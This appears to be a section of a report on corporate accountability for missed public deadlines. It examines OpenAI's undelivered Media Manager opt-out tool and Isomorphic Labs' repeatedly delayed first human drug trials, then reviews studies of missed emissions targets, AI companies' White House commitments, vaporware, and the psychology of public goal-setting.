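Outsiders can see whether a company has released a tool, and they can usually find out whether it has started testing a drug in people. In 2024, OpenAI set a date for a tool that would let artists and writers keep their work out of AI training. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a date for the first human trials at his drug company, Isomorphic Labs. Both dates passed without the promised result, and journalists noticed each time within about three weeks. OpenAI set no new date, while Hassabis set one and later said he had misspoken about the first.

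### What OpenAI said Media Manager would do

OpenAI announced the tool, Media Manager, on 7 May 2024 in *Our approach to data and AI*. Creators would use it to tell the company what they owned and whether it could use their work in research and training. OpenAI wrote that its goal was "to have the tool in place by 2025" and that it hoped the tool would set a standard for the AI industry.

OpenAI already let website owners block its crawler, the program that collects web pages for training. It admitted this solution was incomplete, because many creators do not control the sites where their work appears, and other people quote, repost and remix their work. An illustrator could block the crawler from her own site but not from a fan's blog. Media Manager would have to recognise her drawings wherever they appeared, which OpenAI expected to take "cutting-edge machine learning research".

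For example, suppose a training set contains five copies of a drawing, and the tool has an independent 90% chance of recognising each one. It would catch all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so at least one copy of about two in five such drawings would stay in the training set. To remove every copy of 95% of such drawings, the tool would have to recognise each copy about 99% of the time, even when someone had cropped or recoloured it. If OpenAI loosened the matching to catch altered copies, the tool might start removing other artists' work.

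OpenAI did not say how accurate the tool had to be, so even a crude version might have met the goal. Outsiders could not easily have measured its accuracy either, since they cannot search OpenAI's training data, but they could see whether the tool existed.

### What existed in January 2025

Reporters took "by 2025" to mean before the year began. On 1 January, Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns against training AI on creative work without permission, posted that OpenAI had missed its target. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reported the news five days later. BGR's *It's 2025 And OpenAI's AI Tool To Protect Creators Is Still Missing* (2025) called the tool a broken privacy promise and said nobody could tell when it would come out.

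Creators could still block the crawler and fill in forms asking OpenAI to exclude their work from future datasets. According to DesignRush, critics widely considered these methods insufficient.

People familiar with the project told the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI had rarely treated the tool as an important launch, according to a report quoted in the blog post *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025). One former employee said, "I don't think it was a priority", and did not remember anyone working on it. A small team elsewhere in the company may have worked on it without that person knowing, but OpenAI does not appear to have publicly contradicted the account or explained the delay.

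OpenAI does not appear to have released or withdrawn Media Manager since then, either. In July 2026, the original post still gave the goal as "by 2025", with no note about what had happened. That date had passed even if it meant the end of 2025. The goal has therefore lapsed and, unlike the Superalignment goal, is also overdue.

### Who might have relied on the tool

Many creators distrusted the plan. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, reported an immediate backlash on social media, where one musician objected that an opt-out did not address the work OpenAI had already copied. Newton-Rex thought creators would probably have rejected the tool anyway. So probably few of them based their plans on it.

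OpenAI said in its 2024 post that it trains each new generation of models from scratch on a new dataset. Opting out can keep a drawing out of the next dataset, but it does not undo earlier models' training on it. An illustrator who put off filling in the forms because a better tool was coming could therefore have missed the chance to keep her work out of a whole generation of models.

Courts had less reason to rely on Media Manager, and none appears to have based a decision on it. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI meant the tool partly to answer its critics, and that the tool might have protected the company from copyright claims. But Evan Everist, a partner at the law firm Dorsey, told the site that copyright owners don't have to tell people in advance not to infringe their work. He suggested that the tool might be "more about PR". If he is right, its absence should make little difference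 to whether training on copyrighted work is legal.

Regulators heard about the plan directly from OpenAI, which said it was developing the tool with them and with creators. In a June 2024 letter to the US Copyright Office that discussed AI imitations of people's voices, OpenAI (2024) cited its post announcing Media Manager. The citation does not show that the office relied on the tool.

The British government had more reason to want to know what had happened to OpenAI's tool, because in early 2025 it was consulting on whether to let companies train AI on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Response* (2025), submitted eight weeks into the year, OpenAI warned that the European Union's opt-out system had caused uncertainty because it lacked "clear and scalable technical standards". Less than ten months earlier, the company had hoped that its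 own tool would set a standard.

OpenAI could hold both positions honestly. It might have tried to build the tool, found it harder than expected, and concluded that governments should not base a law on opt-outs. Its failure would then have been useful evidence for the consultation. But if the former employee was right and hardly anyone worked on the tool, the tool's absence is almost no evidence of whether an opt-out system can work. A civil servant would need to know which had happened, and only OpenAI could tell them. A sentence on the original page would probably have met OpenAI's duty to warn, and a second giving the reason would have helped the government even more.

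### Isomorphic Labs' dates for human trials

Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI. Isomorphic builds on AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists who can predict how a molecule will fit can discard poor candidates without making them.

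The technology has improved. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) describes Isomorphic's February 2026 technical report. On the hardest test cases, which least resembled the training data, the company's engine accurately predicted the position of a small molecule about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3.

Even a good prediction needs years of testing before it can become a medicine. Garfinkle (2026) described the usual stages in *The pioneer behind Google Gemini is tackling an even bigger challenge*. Researchers first spend one to three years testing a candidate in the laboratory and in animals. The company then asks a regulator for permission to test it in people. Clinical trials can take another decade, and at least 90% of candidates have historically failed in them. Hassabis's dates were for the start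 of Isomorphic's first clinical trials. Other companies had already reached that stage, including Insilico, which had several drugs in trials in China.

| Date | Speaker | Statement about human trials |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Hassabis, at Davos | "Hopefully" by the end of 2025 |
| July 2025 | Colin Murdoch, then president of Isomorphic | The company is preparing to start |
| 20 January 2026 | Hassabis, at Davos | By the end of 2026 |
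| April 2026 | Max Jaderberg, the new president | Soon, with no firm date |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | He "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical trials |
| 17 November 2026 | Isomorphic | Programmes are moving "towards clinical trials", with no date |

Contemporary reports confirm both dates Hassabis gave. Bloomberg's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025) quoted the first from a World Economic Forum panel in Davos, including his hedge and the words "That's the plan". Ranger (2025), in *AI designed drugs in trials this year, says Google DeepMind chief*, quoted nearly identical words, but his opening sentence dropped the hedge and said the drugs were "set to be" in trials that year. In July, Murdoch told Nolan (2025) of Fortune that Isomorphic was getting ready to test its drugs in people.

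The year ended without a trial. On 20 January 2026, again at Davos, Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) called this a delay from his earlier timeline but reported no reason for it. Two days later, Fortune published Garfinkle's profile, for which Isomorphic had declined to discuss a timeline. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had cancer drugs in preclinical work and still hoped to start clinical trials by the end of the year.

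After that, the company became less specific. In April, Jaderberg told a London audience that human studies were close but gave no firm date, according to Mugglehead. The publication attributed the delay to the complexity of getting from a design to a human test, which is plausible but appears to be its own explanation. When Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May, MedCity News (2026) noted that the company had disclosed no timeline for reaching the clinic, although other outlets still reported that it was aiming for the end of 2026. Later that month, Hassabis declined to give Garfinkle (2026) a timeline in *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’*, saying only that preclinical work on "a bunch of our programs" was going very well.

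### Whether the 2026 date can still be met

On 17 November, pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) reported that Isomorphic Labs had not yet moved any drug candidate into clinical trials. The company's funding announcement (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) mentioned positive preclinical results, "setting the stage for clinical entry", but gave no date for that entry. MoveTheNeedle.news pointed out that the announcement also did not name the first candidate or say when the first person would receive a dose.

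Isomorphic has less than four weeks left. In the United States, a company generally has to wait 30 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration before starting a first human trial, unless the agency clears it sooner. Isomorphic would therefore probably need to have applied by about 1 December to start an American trial this year. It could have applied without announcing it, and other countries have different rules.

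The lack of an entry in a public trial registry would not prove that no trial had begun, because US law does not generally require companies to register phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mainly test safety. But Isomorphic would have good reason to announce its first trial, so silence in January would strongly suggest that it had missed the date. The company might also claim to be "in clinical trials" on the basis of an approved trial application, before anyone had taken the drug, so the date the first participant receives a dose would be a better test.

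Starting trials on time would not show that the drug was any good. A company under pressure could test a weak candidate to meet a date, and probably learn only later that it had wasted money and exposed volunteers to risk for little benefit. Ben Wolf, Isomorphic's chief medical officer, told Garfinkle that he needed "a super medicine" that would make the approach straightforward to test. If the company spent 2025 looking for a better candidate, the delay may have been sensible, but Hassabis did not give that reason.

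### Did Hassabis misspeak?

Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Hassabis told Bloomberg he "misspoke" when he set the 2025 date and had meant pre-clinical trials, which Isomorphic had since begun. If so, the end of 2026 was the company's first date for human trials, so it had not moved that date from 2025.

Hassabis may have misspoken. He was speaking live on a panel that covered many subjects, and the two terms differ only by a prefix. The 2025 date was also very ambitious. Preclinical work takes one to three years, so a drug would normally have had to be in that phase already in January 2025 to be tested in people by December, and Isomorphic did not hire its chief medical officer until June.

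But an optimistic founder would also give an ambitious date. Bloomberg announced drug trials for 2025 in its headline, and by July Murdoch was talking about human tests. Hassabis could easily have corrected the record in January 2026, when he gave the new date on the same stage and Reuters reported it as a delay, but he seems to have done so only in May, 16 months after the original remark. He more likely meant what he said in 2025 and was too optimistic.

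Even if Hassabis had merely misspoken, Scanlon's principle of loss prevention would have required him to warn anyone relying on the date. A smaller drug company might have hurried its own trial, or an investor might have valued Isomorphic as a company about to start clinical trials. Hassabis could have corrected both with a single post in early 2025. Probably few patients relied on the date, since Isomorphic has not named the drug or the disease.

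### Investors and partners

Investors kept funding Isomorphic despite the delay. It had raised $600 million by the time Hassabis gave the second date. It then raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, so about 92% of its $7.7 billion came after the delay became public. Pharmaphorum put its value at an estimated $50 billion. The trade press noticed the missing trials, and R&D World considered the May round notable partly because of what Isomorphic had not yet done.

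Drug companies were not put off either. Johnson & Johnson signed a research agreement with Isomorphic in January 2026. The week after the November funding round, Robinson (2026) reported in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* that MSD would combine its data with Isomorphic's design engine to speed up cancer research.

One explanation is that these backers were paying for a way to design many drugs, and the first trial date mattered little to them. Hassabis told Garfinkle, "We don't measure ourselves by one individual program." A rough calculation gives this view some support. R&D World counted 17 active programmes. If all of them reached trials and each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 83% (1 − 0.9¹⁷), compared with 10% for a single drug. The real figure could be much lower, because some programmes will never reach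 trials and a flaw in the shared design engine could affect them all. Still, an investor who believed in the engine would not have worried much about a year's delay to one drug.

Investors and partners were best placed to penalise Isomorphic for missing its public date, but they had little need to rely on that date because they also had other ways to protect themselves. They could ask to see unpublished results before signing. They could also tie payments to progress. Eli Lilly and Novartis paid Isomorphic $45 million and $37.5 million upfront in 2024, with much larger sums depending on research milestones, whereas no payment depended on the public date.

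One investor, the UK Sovereign AI Fund, does answer to the public because it invests government money. It had backed the company before taking part in the November round. Members of Parliament could ask ministers what the fund knew about the trial schedule when it invested. Nobody appears to have asked yet, but such questions would indirectly give Isomorphic's date something closer to a forum in Bovens's sense.

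### An announced delay and an unannounced one

OpenAI left outsiders to discover that Media Manager was late. Hassabis did somewhat better by telling an audience that Isomorphic's trials would come in 2026, but he gave the new date almost three weeks after the old one had passed, and Reuters had to work out that it was a delay. A warning in autumn 2025 would have been more useful to anyone planning around the trials, and Isomorphic must have known by then that it was not about to dose its first patient.

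Neither company gave a satisfactory reason for its delay. The best explanation for the missing tool came from an anonymous former OpenAI employee. Hassabis explained what he had meant, but not why the trials had taken longer than planned. In Bovens's terms, his exchange with Bloomberg came closer to accountability, because the journalist could question his explanation. But the journalist had no power to see Isomorphic's schedule and could not check whether Hassabis had really meant preclinical work.

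Neither company faced visible consequences beyond some unflattering headlines. If the missing tool hurt anyone, it was probably creators who waited for it. If one of Isomorphic's drugs works, a delay could eventually mean that patients get the treatment a year later.

The new date did make it easier to keep asking about the trials. Mugglehead, Quartz and R&D World all mentioned the missed 2025 date months later, because each had a new statement from Isomorphic to compare it with. If the company has no drug in trials on 1 January 2027, reporters can ask Hassabis about the second date at the next Davos meeting. Most coverage of Media Manager's missed deadline appeared in the first days of 2025, and OpenAI has not announced another date.

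## What happens after missed public targets elsewhere

Seven goals from three companies are too few to show what usually happens when a public target date passes. Researchers have followed much larger groups of companies in other fields, most thoroughly on climate targets.

### Corporate emissions targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies reported to CDP, an organisation whose climate survey covers active emissions targets and progress towards them. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions, either from its own operations or from the energy it bought. The companies' direct emissions were about 5% of the world's annual total.

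Some companies kept answering the survey but stopped reporting on a 2020 target before meeting it. Jiang and colleagues said these targets had "disappeared", and many seem to have lapsed.

| Outcome of the 2020 target | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
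| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Of the 408 companies that did not report success, 320 (78%) had stopped reporting on the target and the other 22% reported a miss. A target's disappearance did not always mean failure, since some companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one with a later date. But where the target that disappeared was a cut in total emissions, the researchers could work out the result from the companies' disclosed emissions, and 63% would have missed. If the same was true of all 320 companies, about 202 more missed their targets, and the real failure rate was about 28%. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

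Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when the year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Instead, the airline was now aiming for net zero by 2045, with a cut of about half in its carbon emissions by 2025 as a nearer target.

Companies that missed their targets seem to have faced almost no consequences. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices or trading over the three days around the release of the survey answers, sustainability reports and news stories. They also compared companies that missed their targets with companies that met them, before and after the results were known. Those that missed did not receive significantly more environmental proposals from shareholders, worse press or lower environmental ratings.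 Because only 88 companies in the study missed their targets, a modest penalty could have gone undetected, but a large one would probably have shown up.

After companies announced their 2020 targets, their environmental ratings and the tone of their media coverage improved, though their share prices did not. The media covered 89 companies' announcements but only 51 companies' results. A company could therefore get most of the credit for a target years before anyone knew whether it would meet the target.

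Companies that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some of them had noticed the lack of consequences for missed targets and announced targets they did not intend to meet. A more innocent explanation is that the most eager companies set targets first and others followed under pressure. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

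The three companies whose misses reached the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, had all admitted them in their own sustainability reports. Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected from the day before the news article to ten days after it, and FedEx's did 4.2% worse. Shareholders submitted environmental proposals to both companies the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the articles caused any of this, since other news could have moved the shares. But Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish companies that admit failure more than those that hide it. An AI lab deciding whether to keep a public log of its goals, as Anthropic does, would have the same reason to hesitate.

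Other parts of the study apply less well to AI labs. Reporters follow the leading labs far more closely than they follow most manufacturers, and they noticed that Media Manager was missing even though OpenAI had not admitted it. But the labs' goals are much harder to check. Companies count emissions in tonnes under shared standards, so the researchers could often tell when a company had missed its target without saying so. Nobody could do the same for Amodei's interpretability goal, because there is no agreed way to count "most model problems" and no annual survey of how many Anthropic can detect.

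The 61% success rate is also a poor guide to how often labs will meet their dates. A company can cut much of its emissions with existing methods, such as buying renewable electricity, but a research goal may depend on a discovery that nobody makes in time. Missing a research goal is therefore weaker evidence of a lack of effort than missing an emissions target.

As one remedy, Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies announce their emissions results on fixed dates, as they do with earnings, so that journalists and investors know when to look. AI labs could easily do the same for research goals, even without a shared unit of measurement.

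### AI companies' commitments to the White House

The most relevant study of AI companies covers promises about conduct, most of them undated. In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

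Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: whether a company secures the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

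The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where at least ten scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results, and both figures are lower than the average for any other commitment. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which they list in the text among 11 companies with no points but give full marks in the table. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. That is more surprising, because a company that pays such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

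The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies got the points automatically for not making models that produce audio or images. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

A zero could mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise but published nothing about it. A company that did 80% of what it promised but documented only 60% of that work would score 48%. It would rank below a company that did half of what it promised and documented all of it, which would score 50%. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security details private.

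A point is not proof of good conduct either, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company also did something that worked against the same promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, though its encrypted messaging prevents it from detecting some child abuse. The researchers also could not tell which of these steps the companies would have taken without the promises.

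Asking companies directly is one way to tell whether they failed to keep a commitment or just didn't publish what they did. A journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies a year after they signed, and six replied. This was closer to a forum in Bovens's sense than a search of published documents, although the companies didn't have to answer and could choose what to say.

The study's main lesson for dated research goals is that they should specify what would count as meeting them. The White House never did this for its commitments, so the researchers had to invent criteria for phrases such as "protect children", much as OpenAI later had to define "intern". At least the White House criteria came from people who did not work for the companies. An outside group could write a similar rubric for the labs' research goals, preferably before the dates arrive. Some goals would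 be easier to score than others, since published documents could settle whether a company has published a policy proposal but not whether interpretability can detect most model problems.

A high score also covers only the eight listed commitments. OpenAI came first despite its unmet compute pledge, which was not one of them.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. They praise a web page that matched Anthropic's voluntary commitments to its actions. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap now adds dates and grades, though the company still grades itself.

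### Vaporware

Software companies often announce products long before they can sell them, and "vaporware" is the usual name for those that arrive very late or never. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 major software products that companies had announced before release between 1985 and 1995. They found that 47% were more than three months late.

Much of this was probably honest error, because software is hard to schedule even when the schedule isn't meant to impress anyone. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm, 84% failed to finish on time, on budget and with every planned feature, and more than 30% never finished.

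But a company can also benefit from a date it does not expect to meet. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* presents a mathematical model in which an established company decides whether to announce a new product while a rival considers making the same one. Neither knows how well the product would sell, though each has a private estimate. The established company may announce untruthfully to discourage the rival, which would rather not enter a market it will have to share. The announcement can backfire if the rival concludes that the market is promising because a well-informed competitor wants to enter it.

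Lateness alone is weak evidence of such a bluff. Suppose 10% of the companies that announce products are bluffing and always deliver late, and 41% of the honest ones are late too. Then about 47% of all products will be late, as in the 2001 study, but only 21% of the late ones will have come from bluffers. Learning that a product was late should about double an observer's suspicion, but an honest mistake is still much more likely.

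Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that the stock market valued announcements that came with evidence and were relatively hard to reverse, but ignored those a company could easily take back. An announced date looks more like an honest plan if the company has hired a team, shown a prototype or spent money it cannot recover, and more like a signal if it has done little work and has a rival close to launching.

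Even announcements without such evidence may be informative. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to make and does not bind the speaker. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, modelled product announcements as cheap talk by a company with a reputation, and found that they could still convey some information about a product's quality. A company that expects to make more announcements has a reason to protect its credibility.

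By these tests, few of the AI dates look like attempts to scare off rivals. When Amodei announced Anthropic's interpretability goal, he urged other companies to invest more in the field rather than stay out of it. OpenAI's dates for automating research would probably not have discouraged competitors who were already trying to do the same. Media Manager looks more suspicious, since one former employee could not remember anyone working on it, but it might have reassured artists and regulators rather than rivals. The models of vaporware focus on rivals and customers, whereas an AI lab also wants to impress recruits, investors and lawmakers. A lab could therefore have a strategic reason to announce a date even if no competitor would change its plans.

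Investors punish companies for late products. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that missed the dates for introducing new products, and found that announcing the delay reduced a company's market value by 5.25% on average. This contrasts sharply with the reaction to missed emissions targets, probably because a late product costs its maker sales, while most of the harm from extra emissions falls on other people.

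The AI goals may differ in the same way. An automated researcher could be worth a great deal to OpenAI, so its investors have reason to ask about a delay. A delay in aligning superintelligence or detecting a model's hidden problems would mostly endanger the public, and investors might not notice it until something went wrong. If so, the safety goals need outside scrutiny most, because investors are least likely to provide it. But investors don't always care about a commercial date either. Isomorphic's investors put in billions of dollars after its first date for human trials had passed.

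Products are also easier to judge than research results, because customers can see whether a program is on sale.

### Whether publicity helps people reach their goals

Psychologists have tested a version of Anthropic's "forcing function" argument on individuals and small groups.

Epton, Currie and Armitage (2017) combined the results of 141 papers in *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*. They included only experiments that randomly assigned people to set a goal or not and otherwise treated both groups alike. Across 384 comparisons and 16,523 participants, goals improved results by 0.34 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.41), which psychologists consider a small effect. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a goal did better than about 63% of those without one.

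Setting goals had a larger effect when the goals were difficult (0.45) than when they were easy (0.25). Among the 255 comparisons where the researchers could tell how private a goal was, the 58 with public goals had effects 0.41 higher. Goals set for a group also had larger effects than goals set for individuals. These results look encouraging for plans like Anthropic's roadmap, which is public, shared among many people and difficult in places.

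However, most of the experiments did not randomly assign people to public or private goals. The finding on publicity comes from comparing experiments that could also have differed in other ways. For instance, experiments in schools and workplaces found larger effects than those in universities. If they also used public goals more often, the setting could explain part of the apparent effect of publicity.

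The experiments were also very unlike AI research. Two thirds of the comparisons used university students, and about half involved mental tasks such as solving a maze. The average follow-up was about two weeks, and no experiment showed whether the effect lasted beyond a year. Most of the difficult goals were achievable, and there were too few improbable ones to analyse, whereas a research goal set four years ahead may well be improbable. Participants solving a maze also didn't have to ship products at the same time, as AI labs do.

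Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009) found in *When Intentions Go Public* that publicity can even make people do less. They ran four experiments with German students who wanted to enter a profession. In the first, 49 psychology students wrote down two things they intended to do for their studies in the coming week. The experimenter read what half of the students had written and told the other half that the page was a mistake and would be thrown away. The students whose intentions were read acted on them on 1.9 days that week on average, compared with 2.7 days for the others.

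That result depended on the students' own reports, so the next two experiments timed the participants. Law students who had said they would make the most of opportunities to study spent 45.7 minutes on practice cases if the experimenter had ignored this intention, and 41.5 minutes if she had noticed it. In the third experiment, aspiring clinical psychologists watched a recording of a therapy session. Those strongly committed to the career watched for about 11 minutes less if their intention to watch such videos had been noticed. For the others, it made almost no difference.

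Gollwitzer and colleagues think recognition gives people a premature sense of having become what they want to be. In their fourth experiment, law students who told a group about their intentions said they felt more like a jurist than students who had kept theirs private. Similarly, if journalists and employees admire a company that wants to be known for safety for announcing an ambitious goal, its leaders may feel less need to do the work. The companies with emissions targets also got their praise early, though that study does not show that praise made them try less.

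These four experiments were small. The 11-minute difference comes from 13 people, and the last experiment had 24 participants. The intentions were mostly vague, and in the first three experiments the audience was a stranger who glanced at a form and gave no sign that they would check on the students later. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggested that a more specific intention, which an audience could easily check, might avoid the problem. On that view, the goal to "detect most model problems" is more at risk than Anthropic's red-teaming goal, which included a comparison to beat.

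Other research suggests that publishing results may matter as much as publishing the goal. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, a meta-analysis of experiments by Harkin and colleagues, found that tracking progress had larger effects when people reported their outcomes or made them public. This is stronger evidence for keeping a log, as on Anthropic's roadmap, than for making an announcement that nobody follows up.

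Across four studies, *When goals are known* (2020) found that people were more committed to a goal, and performed better, when they thought the person who knew about it had higher status than they did. They also worried more about how that person would judge them. A research team might therefore take a date more seriously if its board or a regulator asks about it than if thousands of strangers saw it on a livestream.

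Publicity may also affect how people respond to a miss. Jenny Jiao and Catherine Cole, two marketing researchers, gave people a task, told them they had failed and offered them another try. According to Binghamton University's *Publicly sharing a goal could help you persist after hitting failure*, a public goal made people more likely to persist only if they cared about their reputation. Prompt feedback also helped, whereas people who got feedback late had often found ways to justify the failure. AI labs usually care about their reputations, but feedback on a long research goal can come after the people who set it have left. Leike and Sutskever, for example, left OpenAI more than three years before the Superalignment deadline.
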